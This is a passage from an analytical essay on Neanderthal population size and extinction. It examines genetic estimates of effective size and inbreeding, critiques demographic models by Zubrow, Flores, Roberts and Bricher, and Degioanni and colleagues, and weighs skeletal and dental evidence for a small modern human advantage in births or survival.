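Rogers infers subdivision from a pattern in the PSMC results. The genomes from Vindija, Chagyrskaya Cave in the Altai and the Altai woman all appear to show a fivefold fall in population over the 20,000 years before the individual died. These three people lived up to 60,000 years apart, so a single decline cannot explain all three results. Subdivision explains the pattern without any change in population size. The recent ancestors of a person's two copies of a gene tend to be neighbours, so their lines of descent meet quickly, as they would in a small population. Further back, the ancestors are scattered across many groups, so the lines take longer to meet.

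This is good evidence that Neanderthals lived in partly separate groups, but much weaker evidence that there were 33,000 of them, because the total depends almost entirely on how often groups died out, which nobody knows. Rogers concluded only that low diversity does not imply a small global population.

### How isolated the groups were

Related parents can each pass the same stretch of DNA to their child, leaving long sections where the child's two copies are identical. Recombination, the shuffling of DNA in each generation, shortens these sections over time, so longer ones indicate a more recent shared ancestor. A section of 10 centimorgans (a unit based on how often recombination breaks up a stretch of DNA) typically goes back about five generations, and one of 2.5 centimorgans about 20.

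The Altai Neanderthals had many sections of the genome where the two inherited copies were identical. Prüfer and colleagues found that the Altai woman's parents were as closely related as half-siblings. Massilani, Peyrégne and colleagues (2026), in *A high-coverage Neandertal genome from the Altai Mountains reveals population structure*, sequenced a man who lived in the same cave about 110,000 years ago. Identical sections made up 24% of his genome, compared with 20% for the Altai woman and for a woman from Chagyrskaya, and 14% for the Vindija woman. The range was 1% to 6% for three modern humans who lived between about 45,000 and 7,000 years ago. The team simulated populations of different sizes and found that all three Altai individuals probably came from groups of fewer than 50. An earlier analysis of the Chagyrskaya genome had suggested a group of fewer than 60.

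These people lived at the eastern edge of the Neanderthal range, tens of thousands of years before modern humans settled in Europe. The evidence from later Neanderthals in the west is quite different. In *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe*, Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues (2026) sequenced the genome of a woman from Goyet in Belgium who lived about 45,000 years ago. It had no excess of homozygous sections longer than 10 centimorgans, and so no sign of recent inbreeding. The team also found no close relatives among the Belgian and French Neanderthals it could compare, whereas Chagyrskaya had several. The Goyet woman was heterozygous at 1.5 sites in 10,000, compared with 1.2 for the Altai man who lived some 65,000 years earlier, so diversity had not fallen over time.

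The strongest candidate for an isolated late group is that of Thorin, a Neanderthal from Grotte Mandrin in the Rhône valley. His mitochondrial DNA belongs to a lineage that separated early from those of most other late Neanderthals. If his radiocarbon date of 53,000 to 48,000 years ago is right, his people may have spent a very long time apart from their neighbours. But estimates from his mitochondrial DNA alone make him more than 100,000 years old, in which case we can learn little from him about the last Neanderthals. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues found the same lineage in a tooth from Couvin in Belgium, which also has conflicting dates. If both radiocarbon dates are correct, the lineage was probably widespread in western Europe, and Thorin's people were less unusual than they first appeared.

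Small local effective population sizes are also normal for hunter-gatherers. *Ancient DNA and deep population structure in sub-Saharan African foragers* gives effective sizes of around 500 to 1,500 for many African forager groups today, though they belong to a species of billions. An effective size calculated from long identical sections of DNA reflects population size, how densely people live and how far away they find partners.

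### From effective size to living people

Published estimates of the number of Neanderthals alive at one time range from about 5,000 to 70,000. *Blood groups of Neandertals and Denisova decrypted* gives the upper figure as a maximum for the warm period about 120,000 years ago, when Neanderthals were most numerous.

Most of this range comes from uncertainty about the ratio of effective size to census size. An effective size of 2,400 implies about 5,000 living Neanderthals if the ratio was one half, while an effective size of 3,400 implies 68,000 if it was one twentieth. The ratio depends on the population's age structure, how much the number of children varied from person to person and how often groups died out, none of which is known for Neanderthals.

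Some published conversions also use estimates for modern humans. *Genetic Evidence of Geographical Groups among Neanderthals* assumed a ratio of one half and starting populations of 25,000 to 200,000. It took the population range from estimates for later modern humans because there was so little information about Neanderthals. That is reasonable for setting up a simulation, but the same numbers can't then be used to compare the two species.

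An effective size also covers tens of thousands of years and mostly reflects the periods when the population was smallest. A population that reached 70,000 in a warm phase and fell to a few thousand in a cold one could have an effective size close to the lower figure. The genetic estimates therefore cannot show whether the Neanderthal population was large or small when modern humans met them.

### Comparison with modern humans at contact

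In the genomes that Massilani and colleagues compared, modern humans were heterozygous at 6 to 8 sites in 10,000, and the two oldest Neanderthals at 1.2 and 1.7. With the mutation rate above, the simple formula gives effective sizes of about 11,000 to 14,000 for modern humans and 2,100 to 3,000 for Neanderthals, so the modern human figure is 3.5 to 7 times as large. Other commonly used figures give a smaller gap. Guillaume Achaz, who reviewed Rogers's 2024 paper for Peer Community In, remarked that a Neanderthal effective size of 3,600 is not so far below the 10,000 that geneticists often give for modern humans.

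Genetic differences between regions also suggest that Neanderthal populations were small. Massilani and colleagues found that eastern and western Neanderthals were slightly more different from each other than the Mbuti of Central Africa are from the highlanders of New Guinea. Yet the two Neanderthal lines had a combined 115,000 years of separate history, while the Mbuti and Papuan lines had 260,000 to 440,000. Genetic drift is faster in smaller populations, so Neanderthals probably had an effective population size roughly 2.5 to 4.5 times smaller than that of the Mbuti and Papuan lines.

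However, these ratios describe long-term averages for whole species, and most modern humans lived in Africa. The people who entered Europe carried genetic diversity that their ancestors had built up in Africa. Even with an effective size of 500, they would have kept 90% of it after 100 generations, or about 2,900 years. A modern human from 45,000 years ago could have had four times the heterozygosity of a Neanderthal while belonging to a smaller population.

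Long identical sections are a better guide to conditions at the time because they form within a few dozen generations. Only one of the three modern humans in the comparison, a man from Ust'-Ishim in Siberia, lived close to the time of contact. The simulations placed both him and the Vindija Neanderthal in groups of more than 50 but did not distinguish the sizes of their groups beyond that. His lower share of identical sections suggests that his people had a larger or better-connected pool of partners, but one man from Siberia cannot represent the modern humans who reached France or Spain.

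It is equally hard to estimate the ratio of modern humans to Neanderthals from the direction of interbreeding. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues note that all 13 modern human genomes from Eurasia older than 40,000 years contain Neanderthal DNA, while none of 16 Neanderthals from the last 50,000 years shows recent modern human ancestry. A large difference in numbers might produce this pattern, but so might a tendency for mixed couples to raise their children among modern humans.

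The genetic evidence supports no particular ratio of modern humans to Neanderthals at contact. It is compatible with the tenfold difference that Mellars and French proposed for south-western France, but also with equal local numbers or a Neanderthal majority in the first generations. It does support the view that modern humans could draw on a larger and more diverse source population in Africa, while Neanderthals had been few for hundreds of thousands of years.

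## Models in which a small difference in births or deaths decides the outcome

Neither site counts nor genomes establish how many modern humans and Neanderthals there were when they met, but in one family of models these numbers hardly affect the outcome. These models give modern humans a slightly higher growth rate, from more births or fewer deaths. If that advantage lasts long enough, a few newcomers can replace a large resident population. However, as with the depositors in Hardin's savings bank, an advantage that is certain to win eventually can take longer to do so than the few thousand years in which Neanderthals were replaced.

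### The arithmetic of a small edge

Let N₁ be the number of modern humans and N₂ the number of Neanderthals. If they grow at rates of g₁ and g₂ per head per year, each number changes exponentially, and dividing one by the other leaves only the difference between the rates:

N₁/N₂ at time t = (N₁/N₂ at the start) × exp(st), where s = g₁ − g₂

Both populations may be growing or both may be shrinking. A hard winter that raises both death rates equally drops out of the equation, and so does crowding that slows both equally. If the edge varies from century to century, s is its average over the whole period. The time that the ratio takes to change by a factor of X is then:

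t = ln(X)/s

A thousandfold change in the ratio of modern humans to Neanderthals is a convenient benchmark for replacement, because it takes modern humans from about 3% of the combined population to about 97%. The natural logarithm of 1,000 is 6.9, so the change takes 6.9/s years. With an advantage of 1% per generation of 25 years, s is 0.0004 per year and the change takes about 17,000 years. With an advantage of 1% per year, it takes about 690 years, so a percentage is of little use without its unit of time.

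By the same formula, a thousandfold change in 5,000 years requires an edge of about 0.14% a year, or 3.5% per generation. If Neanderthal couples raised an average of two children to adulthood, modern human couples would have needed to raise 2.07, or seven more children for every 100 couples.

Starting numbers matter little because they enter the calculation only through the logarithm. If Neanderthals were ten times as numerous at first contact as assumed, modern humans with an advantage of 0.14% a year would need only about 1,700 more years to make up the difference. The choice of endpoint can matter more. Going from 100 modern humans among 10,000 Neanderthals to 10,000 modern humans and a single Neanderthal is a millionfold change, which takes twice as long as a thousandfold one.

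### Competition for the same land

So far s is just a number. The Lotka–Volterra model shows how it could arise from a difference in carrying capacity. Suppose that both populations have the same maximum growth rate, r, and that their niches overlap completely. The two growth rates then depend on the combined total T:

Modern humans: g₁ = r(1 − T/K₁)

Neanderthals: g₂ = r(1 − T/K₂)

Once modern humans have nearly filled the land, T is close to K₁. Modern human numbers stop changing, and the Neanderthal growth rate becomes:

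g₂ = r(1 − K₁/K₂) = −r(K₁/K₂ − 1)

The Neanderthal population therefore shrinks at a rate of r(K₁/K₂ − 1). With carrying capacities of 1,100 for modern humans and 1,000 for Neanderthals, and a maximum growth rate of 2% a year, it declines by 0.2% a year. The table gives the time for a thousandfold decline after modern humans have reached their carrying capacity.

| Modern human advantage in carrying capacity | r = 1% a year | r = 2% a year | r = 3% a year |
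|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69,000 years | 35,000 years | 23,000 years |
| 10% | 6,900 years | 3,500 years | 2,300 years |
| 50% | 1,400 years | 690 years | 460 years |
| 100% | 690 years | 350 years | 230 years |

The times shorten as r rises because populations that can grow quickly when they have room also shrink quickly when they have too little.

The takeover itself adds to these times. While modern humans are rare, T is close to K₂ and the modern human population grows at r(1 − K₂/K₁), which is 0.18% a year in the example. Going from 1% modern humans to 99% takes about 4,800 years. A 10% advantage in carrying capacity is about the smallest that fits the archaeological timetable, unless populations could grow much faster than 2% a year.

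If modern humans could have supported ten times as many people as Neanderthals on the same land and food, the formula predicts that Neanderthals would have declined by 18% a year once modern humans had filled a valley, and disappeared within decades. The equation is probably unreliable at such extremes, but with an advantage this large, an overlap of thousands of years within one region would need another explanation, such as different niches or a slow spread of modern humans through the region.

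Even when incomplete overlap does not prevent exclusion, it slows it. With a competition coefficient of a, the rate of decline becomes r(aK₁/K₂ − 1). In the example, lowering the coefficient from 1 to 0.95 cuts the decline from 0.2% to 0.09% a year, so a thousandfold fall takes about 7,700 years instead of 3,500.

### How large an edge the timetable requires

The best-known figure comes from the American archaeologist Ezra Zubrow, whose 1989 chapter is usually cited as showing that Neanderthals with about 2% higher mortality than modern humans would have died out in some 30 generations. Roberts and Bricher (2018), in *Modeling the Disappearance of the Neanderthals Using Concepts of Population Dynamics*, describe the work differently. They report that the model's inputs were the starting populations, their growth rates, the rates of competition or replacement, and the chance that the two populations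 came into contact. By their account, Zubrow ran the model more than 300 times, and Neanderthals almost always died out between 2,500 and 7,500 years after contact, though a small set of values allowed the two populations to coexist for a reasonable number of generations.

Roberts and Bricher attribute the 2% figure to a second, age-structured model that Zubrow published in 2000. In that model, Neanderthals died out after 1,000 to 7,500 years. The familiar figure of thirty generations is 750 years at 25 years per generation, or about 1,000 years at 33, so it matches at most the fastest end of that range.

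Roberts and Bricher do not say whether the 2% is per year or per generation, or whether it is a proportion of the death rate. Each reading can be tested with the formula, assuming that about 3% of people died each year.

| Meaning of "2% higher mortality" | Difference per year | Change in the ratio in 750 years | Time for a thousandfold change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 extra deaths per 100 people each year | 2% | 3.3 million-fold | 350 years |
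| 2 extra deaths per 100 people each generation | 0.08% | 1.8-fold | 8,600 years |
| Death rate 2% higher (3.06% a year instead of 3%) | 0.06% | 1.6-fold | 11,500 years |

A difference in mortality alone could account for the replacement of Neanderthals within 30 generations only if it means two extra deaths per 100 people every year. That would not be a small difference, since it raises the death rate from 3% a year to 5%. On either of the other readings, the ratio of modern humans to Neanderthals would less than double in 30 generations.

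Mortality alone probably does not explain how quickly the Neanderthals disappeared. Roberts and Bricher describe the second model's result as also depending on direct interactions with modern humans, and in the first model every contact put Neanderthals at a disadvantage. Those interactions could account for most of the speed. Zubrow concluded from the earlier model that Neanderthals died out because they were a small population facing competition, not because they lacked adaptive characteristics. But a model in which they lose from every contact already assumes that they were inferior in some way, whatever the cause.

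A simpler model makes the size of the edge easier to see. The physicist J. C. Flores, in *A mathematical model for Neanderthal extinction* (1998), gave both populations the same birth rate, F, and a slightly different death rate:

dN₂/dt = N₂(F − β)

dN₁/dt = N₁(F − qβ)

F = α − δ(N₁ + N₂)

Here β is the Neanderthal death rate and q is the "parameter of similarity", which Flores writes as s. Modern humans die at q times the Neanderthal rate, so a q of 0.99 means their death rate is 1% lower, and a q of 1 makes the two populations identical. The birth rate starts at α and falls by δ for every person of either kind, so the niches overlap completely. Subtracting one growth rate from the other cancels F, and the ratio of Neanderthals to modern humans falls as exp(−β(1 − q)t).

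Flores defined the extinction time as 1/(β(1 − q)), where 1/β is the average lifetime. He took the extinction time to be between 5,000 and 10,000 years and the average lifetime to be between 30 and 40 years. These ranges put 1 − q between 0.003 (30/10,000) and 0.008 (40/5,000), so q lies between 0.992 and 0.997. On this calculation, a difference in mortality of less than 1% was enough to drive Neanderthals to extinction in that time.

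But Flores's "extinction time" is only the time the ratio takes to fall to 1/e, or 37%, of its starting value. If the two populations began with equal numbers, Neanderthals would still make up 27% of the total at the end of it. The ratio takes 6.9 times as long to fall a thousandfold, or about 35,000 to 69,000 years with Flores's values. For it to fall that far in 5,000 to 10,000 years, q has to be between about 0.945 and 0.979. Neanderthal mortality would then have been 2% to 6% higher than that of modern humans, which is still a modest difference but several times the one Flores reported.

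The parameter q is also calculated from the extinction date. Any replacement time would have produced some value of q, so it cannot support the claim that Neanderthals died out because of their mortality. Flores called it curious that his result matched a ratio of 0.995 from toolmaking, which compares the blows per stage for a Neanderthal tool (111 blows in four stages) with those for a modern human one (251 blows in nine stages). The match is surely a coincidence, because blows per stage have no known connection with death rates.

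Flores also found that with a constant inflow of modern humans, Neanderthal extinction was the only stable outcome. When he let modern humans spread across a landscape, they advanced as a wave at a speed of about 2√(D(α − qβ)), where D measures how readily people move and α − qβ is the growth rate on empty land. On land that Neanderthals had already filled, newcomers would at first grow at only β(1 − q), or 0.01% to 0.02% a year with his values. If the population could grow by 2% a year on empty land, the same formula would give a speed 10 to 14 times lower through occupied land, so a small advantage slows the invasion as well as local replacement.

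### Making food part of the model

In all these equations the food supply is hidden inside the carrying capacity. Roberts and Bricher made it a third population, R, which they treated as reindeer. Their equation for Neanderthals has the form:

dN₂/dt = (b − m)N₂(1 − N₂/K₂) − kN₁N₂

The birth rate b, the death rate m and the carrying capacity K₂ all depend on the number of reindeer:

- b = b_max × R²/(a² + R²), which stays low while reindeer are scarce and hard to find, then rises towards a maximum
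- m = (v + m_min × R)/(v + R), which is 100% a year with no reindeer and falls towards a minimum as they become plentiful
- K₂ = K_max × R/(c + R), which rises from zero towards a maximum

The last term of the main equation, kN₁N₂, represents interference, which is any direct harm that modern humans did to Neanderthals through conflict, disease or keeping them away from good sites. The matching equation for modern humans adds a term for immigration, which stops once their population reaches its carrying capacity. The reindeer population grows logistically, and hunting by both groups reduces it.

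Roberts and Bricher first gave Neanderthals a slightly higher minimum death rate and switched off interference. Both human populations approached their carrying capacities and coexisted. This result differs from Flores's because of how the model represents competition. The crowding term for Neanderthals includes only the Neanderthal population, so modern humans can affect them only by interfering or by eating their reindeer. Because fossil evidence suggests that reindeer did not decline in this period, Roberts and Bricher made the effect of hunting very small. With a steady supply of reindeer, their equation reduces to the Lotka–Volterra model with a competition coefficient of kK₂/(b − m). Without interference, that coefficient is zero, so the two populations barely compete for reindeer even though both eat them.

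Neanderthals disappeared in four further simulations, through a different process in each. All four ran from 44,000 to 39,000 years ago and began with 20,000 Neanderthals and no modern humans. The modern human population then quickly rose to its limit of 50,000.

| What changed | Size of change needed |
|---|---|
| Cooling climate harmed Neanderthals | About 20% worse birth rate, death rate and carrying capacity |
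| Higher minimum death rate for Neanderthals | 4.1% a year, against 3% for modern humans |
| Neanderthals needed more reindeer for the same survival | About a 6% modern human advantage in v |
| Interference hurt Neanderthals more | About 1.6 times the effect on modern humans |

Roberts and Bricher describe the death rate in the second simulation as roughly 25% higher, but 4.1% is 37% higher than 3%. They thought even 25% was too much to be the whole explanation, because they read the archaeological evidence as suggesting only a slight difference. Adult death rates may not have differed at all. WashU's *Longevity unlikely to have aided early modern humans* reports Trinkaus's finding that both groups had about the same proportion of adults over 40.

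The difference has to be so large in this simulation because modern humans take almost nothing from Neanderthals, who die out only when their deaths exceed their births. The maximum birth rate is 4% a year, so Neanderthals survive with a death rate of 3% and die out with one of 4.1%. At the higher rate, they would have died out even in a Europe with no modern humans. They would also have died out without modern humans in the simulation of a cooling climate, where births fell from 4% to 3% a year and the population began to shrink after 4,000 years, and in the one where they needed more reindeer. But in Flores's model, modern humans fill the shared space and push Neanderthal births below deaths, so a much smaller difference is enough.

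Only the fourth simulation involves real pressure from modern humans. The 50,000 newcomers have to remove Neanderthals faster than the Neanderthals can replace themselves. With births of 4% and deaths of 3%, the Neanderthal population can grow by at most about 1% a year. For it to fall from 20,000 people to one in 5,000 years, losses to modern humans must exceed growth by about 0.2% a year. The ratio of 1.6 means little without the size of k, because weak interference would not eliminate Neanderthals however lopsided it was.

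Roberts and Bricher found four routes to the same result, and sensibly concluded that a hypothesis gains little support from a simulation that reproduces a known extinction. Their model has 21 parameters besides the starting numbers, and archaeologists can estimate few of them. Roberts and Bricher thought either a small advantage in using food or slightly more harmful interference could have been enough to cause the extinction, but they knew of no archaeological evidence on either.

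They also describe two earlier models whose conclusions were less favourable to competitive exclusion. Faria (2000) used three equations with a shared resource, as they did, and found that competition, genocide, disease and interbreeding were each insufficient. Sørensen (2011) tracked Neanderthal births and deaths year by year, concluded that neither food shortage nor climate change could explain the extinction, and suggested an infectious disease carried by modern humans.

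### Decline without a rival

Degioanni, Bonenfant and colleagues (2019), in *Living on the edge*, came to nearly the opposite view from Sørensen. They argued that a slight fall in fertility could have driven the Neanderthals extinct without any catastrophe or intervention by modern humans, who are not included in their model.

The model follows only females and starts with 35,000 of them, half of a published maximum of 70,000 Neanderthals. They live in southern, northern and eastern Europe, and some of those aged 16 to 18 move between these regions each year. The model sorts the females in each region into 35 age classes. A table of rates, known as a Leslie matrix, gives the chance that a female in each class survives the year and the average number of daughters she has. Multiplying the current numbers by the matrix gives the next year's population.

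Nobody has such rates for Neanderthals, so the team used rates from recent hunter-gatherers and great apes. In the starting version, 72% of infants survive their first year, and annual survival after that ranges from 95.5% to 99%. Women aged 18 to 20 average 0.1415 daughters a year, and older mothers average 0.27. Each year, the team drew new survival rates and numbers of births at random around these averages. They ran each scenario 10,000 times over 10,000 years and counted the population as extinct once it fell below 5,000.

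They then reduced births to the youngest mothers, because first-time mothers are often the first affected when large mammals run short of food. At the model's birth rates, women aged 18 to 20 bear about a seventh of all daughters, so a 2.7% cut in their births lowers total births by only about 0.4% per generation. The last column of the table comes from the formula ln(X)/s. A fall from 35,000 to 5,000 is sevenfold, and ln(7) is 1.95.

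| Cut in births to youngest mothers | Runs that fell below 5,000 | Reported mean time | Time from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | – | – |
| 2.7% | 53% | 11,242 years | 12,400 years |
| About 5% | 75% | 7,134 years | 7,400 years |
| 8% | 93% | 4,811 years | 4,200 years |

A one-line calculation gives nearly the same results as the 105-by-105 matrix, so the age classes, regions and random years have little effect on how long the decline takes. The important assumption is that the starting population is exactly balanced between growth and decline, which means that any lasting cut in its growth rate, however small, makes it shrink.

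Degioanni and colleagues summarise the three cuts as leading to extinction in 10,000, 6,000 and 4,000 years. The table gives reasons for caution. Even without a cut, the population falls below the threshold in 26% of runs, and the eastern group does so in 60%. If every 10,000 years carried a 26% risk, Neanderthals would have had a chance of about 1 in 400 of surviving for 200,000 years, roughly as long as they did. With the 2.7% cut, which received most of the attention, 47% of the simulated populations were still above the threshold at the end. The mean time of 11,242 years is longer than the runs, so it cannot be a simple average of the times at which populations fell below the threshold.

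According to the list of inputs, the youngest mothers in the east start with 0.17 daughters a year, but the table of results gives 0.1415 for all three regions. If the list is correct, reducing the rate to 0.1376 cuts it by 19% in the east. The eastern group also loses people to its neighbours, with 0.5% of its young people moving north each year and only 0.1% of young northerners moving east. It dies out first in the simulations, in large part because of these migration rates.

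The extinction threshold is even more important. The model counts only females, so the threshold of 5,000 represents a population of about 10,000. Some published estimates put the whole Neanderthal population at about 5,000, which would count as extinct from the start. The team chose the threshold as a point of no return, but the genetic evidence suggests that Neanderthals survived for a very long time in small numbers. If the population kept shrinking at the average rate in the 2.7% scenario, it would take more than another 40,000 years to fall from 5,000 females to one, though chance would probably finish it sooner.

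The starting number affects the extinction time but not the growth rate, although Degioanni and colleagues state that it does not affect their results. A population that began with 10,000 females would only have to halve to reach the threshold, which takes about a third as long as a sevenfold fall.

They also tested lower infant survival while keeping births unchanged. A 0.4% reduction led to extinction in 10,000 years, and a 1% reduction in almost 6,000. The 0.4% result agrees well with the fertility result, because losing 0.4% of infants has almost the same effect as 0.4% fewer births. Scimex's *Did declining fertility wipe out the Neanderthals?* wrongly presents the 0.4% as a drop in fertility in addition to lower infant survival.

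However, the study reports extinction in 20 years for a 5% reduction, which cannot be right. Even if every baby born in those 20 years had died, the survival rates in the model would leave more than 13,000 of the original 35,000 females alive, well above the threshold. A 5% loss of infants in each generation lowers the growth rate by about 0.2% a year. At that rate, a sevenfold fall takes about 1,000 years. The error makes the population look far more fragile than the model implies. Reducing adult survival by 10% a year would cause a collapse within decades, but a loss that large represents a war or an epidemic, not a slight disadvantage.

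The model's most serious weakness is that fertility cannot recover as the population shrinks. Each year's population is last year's multiplied by the matrix, and the average rates are the same for 35,000 females as for 6,000. A smaller population would have had more game per person, so if food shortage had lowered fertility, as Degioanni and colleagues suggest, fertility should have risen again as numbers fell.

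In the logistic equation, even a weak tendency to recover would keep these small losses from causing extinction. A lasting loss of d per year only lowers the equilibrium population from K to K(1 − d/r), where r is the yearly growth rate of an uncrowded population. The 2.7% cut in births to the youngest mothers amounts to a loss of about 0.016% a year. If r were 1% for Neanderthals, the cut would reduce 35,000 females to about 34,400, where the decline would stop. The 8% cut would reduce them to about 33,400.

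If modern humans hunted the game that a shrinking Neanderthal population left behind, the remaining Neanderthals would not benefit from their smaller numbers, and their births would stay low. This competition justifies leaving out the feedback in which births recover as a population shrinks, but it also makes modern humans essential to an explanation meant to work without them.

Even then, the reported cuts are too small to change the ratio of modern humans to Neanderthals a thousandfold in 5,000 years. The 2.7% cut would take about 44,000 years and the 8% cut about 15,000. To produce the change in 5,000 years, births to the youngest mothers would have to be about a quarter lower, or births to all mothers about 3.5% lower. More infant deaths could have the same effect. With the survival rates in this model, 28 of every 100 babies die in their first year, and an increase to between 30 and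 31 would be enough, provided that modern humans ate the food that the missing Neanderthals would have eaten.

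## Physical evidence for a modern human advantage in births or survival

To replace Neanderthals in about 5,000 years through growth alone, modern humans needed a growth advantage of roughly 0.14% a year. Researchers have suggested that it came from longer adult lives, earlier weaning, lighter bodies, a wider diet, a better division of labour, more cooking or warmer clothing. Any of these would have had to raise births, lower deaths or increase the number of people the land could support. The table shows how small a change in each would have been enough by itself.

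| Form of the advantage | Modern humans | Neanderthals |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths at every age | 3% a year | 3.14% a year |
| Babies who die in their first year | 28 in 100 | 30 to 31 in 100 |
| Average time between births | 3.1 years | 3.1 years and 40 days |
| People the land can support, if numbers can grow by up to 2% a year | 1,070 | 1,000 |

The interval of 3.1 years is the average for five recent hunter-gatherer populations, as given in *Menopause Averted a Midlife Energetic Crisis*.

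### Adult lifespans

Women in those five populations have their last child at about 38, so a woman who dies at 30 usually leaves fewer children. Older adults can also help feed their grandchildren. In 2004 the anthropologists Rachel Caspari and Sang-Hee Lee argued that modern humans gained this kind of advantage over Neanderthals. They sorted fossil adults by the wear on their wisdom teeth and classed them as old if they had reached at least twice the age at which those teeth emerge. In living people, that threshold is about 40. They found 0.39 old adults for every young one among Neanderthals, and 2.08 among modern humans of the Upper Palaeolithic, the period of the Aurignacian and later traditions. On these figures, 28% of Neanderthal adults and 68% of modern human adults lived to be old.

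Hawkes and O'Connell (2005), in *How old is human longevity?*, replied that the ratio does not measure lifespan. Species that live longer also mature later, so the ratio hardly varies among living primates. They calculated it as 0.97 for Japanese macaques, 1.09 for chimpanzees and 1.12 for human hunter-gatherers. In their view, a fivefold increase from Neanderthals to modern humans must come from errors in estimating age, the poorer preservation of old people's bones, or differences in where people of different ages died and how others treated their bodies.

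Their comparison is slightly uneven because they counted living adults, while Caspari and Lee counted dead ones. Death rates rise in old age, so the dead are older on average than the living, and a ratio of 2.08 among skeletons is less surprising than it looks beside 1.12 among the living. That makes the Neanderthal ratio the unusual one. But in western Asia, Neanderthals and early modern humans do not differ significantly on this measure, which is hard to explain if the two species had different natural lifespans.

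In *Late Pleistocene adult mortality patterns and modern human establishment* (2011), Trinkaus found similarly low shares of older adults among Neanderthals and modern humans. According to Discover Magazine's *Short-Lived?*, only about a quarter of adults in either group lived into their 40s. This roughly agrees with Caspari and Lee's figure for Neanderthals, so Trinkaus disagrees with them mostly about modern humans.

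Taken literally, such early deaths would have made it hard for either population to maintain itself. If only a quarter of 20-year-olds reached 40, nearly 7% of adults died every year. A woman in the five recent populations has about 6.2 children if she lives through her childbearing years. If those births were spread evenly between the ages of 20 and 38, so many early deaths would reduce the average to about 3.5, and 56% of children would have to reach adulthood to keep the population steady. Trinkaus thought the samples were probably biased, partly because highly mobile groups may have left few remains of old people where archaeologists look.

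A study of head injuries weakly suggests a difference in survival. Earth Magazine's *Neanderthals and humans suffered similar levels head injuries* reports that the two groups had similar rates of head injury, but that injured Neanderthals were more likely to have died before 30. They may have been injured younger or died sooner afterward.

### How large a difference skeletons can reveal

Trinkaus concluded that any demographic advantage for modern humans "must have been the result of increased fertility and/or reduced immature mortality", in a passage that WashU quotes. This rules out too much, because a sample of skeletons would miss a small but decisive difference in adult deaths. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of adults who died after 40 in two random samples of n₁ and n₂ skeletons, the 95% margin of error on the difference between them is:

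1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

With 100 skeletons in each group and shares near one half, the 95% margin of error for the difference between the shares is 1.96 × √0.005, or about 14 percentage points. A real difference of 2 points would be hard to distinguish from sampling error. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 4,800 skeletons in each group, and an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference would take about 9,800.

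The gap that matters could be smaller still. If half of modern human adults lived past 40, a Neanderthal death rate 0.14 percentage points a year higher would lower the Neanderthal share to 48.6%, a gap of only 1.4 points. A gap of 14 points would require a Neanderthal death rate about 1.6 percentage points a year higher, which would increase the ratio of modern humans to Neanderthals a thousandfold in roughly 420 years. A hundred skeletons from each side can therefore reveal only an advantage large enough to complete the replacement within a few centuries. In the abstract, Trinkaus allows for "subtle and paleontologically invisible changes" in human populations at this time.

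More fossils would narrow the margin of error but would not remove the biases. *A new method for estimating growth and fertility rates using age-at-death ratios* avoids some of them by comparing the number of people who died after the age of 5 with the number who died after 20. Researchers can identify both ages fairly reliably, and the calculation excludes infants, whose remains are most often missing. However, the method is designed for cemeteries, and Neanderthal skeletons come from many sites and span tens of thousands of years. It also cannot detect a difference in infant mortality, though an extra two or three deaths per hundred Neanderthal infants would have been enough for modern humans to replace them.

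### Childhood stress

When a young child is ill or badly fed, thin bands or pits may form in the enamel of the growing teeth, and the position of these defects shows roughly when this happened. Limmer, Santon and colleagues (2024), in *Differences in childhood stress between Neanderthals and early modern humans*, examined 867 teeth from 176 individuals and found that Neanderthal and modern human teeth were about equally likely to have such defects.

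Stress peaked around weaning and then declined in modern humans, but in Neanderthals it continued to rise after weaning and peaked at a stage of tooth growth that Neanderthal children reached at about two and a half to four years old. At that stage, Limmer and colleagues identified 15 episodes of stress among 35 Neanderthals and 5 among 37 modern humans. They suggest that modern humans may have looked after weaned children better.

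Enamel defects are the most direct sign of a difference in childhood between Neanderthals and modern humans, but their connection with death rates is uncertain. A defect forms only if the child survives long enough for the enamel to keep growing, so a population in which more sick children died could have fewer defects. Many of the modern humans in the sample also lived thousands of years after the Neanderthals disappeared.

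### Weaning, birth spacing and pregnancy

Frequent suckling delays ovulation, as *Bone spoons for prehistoric babies* explains, so mothers who wean earlier can have their next child sooner. Chemical changes in teeth show when a baby first ate anything besides milk. *Reading hominin life history in fossil bones and teeth* (Cerrito, Burkart and van Schaik, 2026) puts this age at about six, seven and nine months in different Neanderthals, compared with about six months in living people.

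These ages are weak evidence of birth spacing, because mothers keep breastfeeding long after a baby's first solid food. Children in recent hunter-gatherer groups are fully weaned at about two and a half years. Cerrito and colleagues call the start of weaning "only a poor proxy" for birth intervals, which nobody has measured in any extinct human species. A delay of 40 days would have been enough, but the estimates for individual Neanderthals differ by three months.

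Cementum, the tissue that covers the roots of teeth, may eventually provide better evidence. It grows in yearly layers throughout life, and pregnancy can change their appearance. Researchers have used it to estimate that two Neanderthal women from Krapina in Croatia had their first child at 15.5 and 16.6, about three years earlier than is usual among recent hunter-gatherers. If that was typical and the rest of their reproductive lives was the same, Neanderthal women would have had time for one more child than modern human women. Two women are too few to establish this. Researchers would need about 650 birth intervals from each group to detect a difference of 40 days, if intervals typically varied by a year around the average.

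A longer pregnancy would also have spaced births further apart. The economist Angus Chu (2022), in *Natural Selection and Neanderthal Extinction in a Malthusian Economy*, cites Trinkaus's 1986 suggestion that the relatively large Neanderthal pelvis might indicate a pregnancy of at least 11 months. Two extra months per child would more than cover the 40 days. But Zollikofer, Ponce de León and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Neanderthal development, childbirth, and locomotion*, reconstructed a nearly complete pelvis of a young Neanderthal woman from south-eastern Spain. They found that the parts important for birth were "remarkably similar" in Neanderthal and modern women. The finding rests on two Neanderthal women, but it removes most of the reason to expect longer pregnancies or more dangerous births.

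### The cost of a heavier body

Neanderthals were stockier and more muscular than modern humans and probably needed more food. The same herd would then have supported fewer of them. If each Neanderthal needed 7% more food, the difference in carrying capacity would match the last row of the table.

Whether this helped modern humans depends on how the food was divided. If everyone obtained the same amount, Neanderthals would go short first and their numbers would fall. If each Neanderthal caught and ate 7% more than a modern human, both populations would go short at the same time. In the Lotka–Volterra model, one Neanderthal would then slow the growth of the modern human population as much as 1.07 modern humans would, which exactly cancels the difference in carrying capacity. The heavier body was therefore a handicap only if it did not bring in enough extra food to meet its extra needs, and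 greater strength may well have made Neanderthals better hunters.

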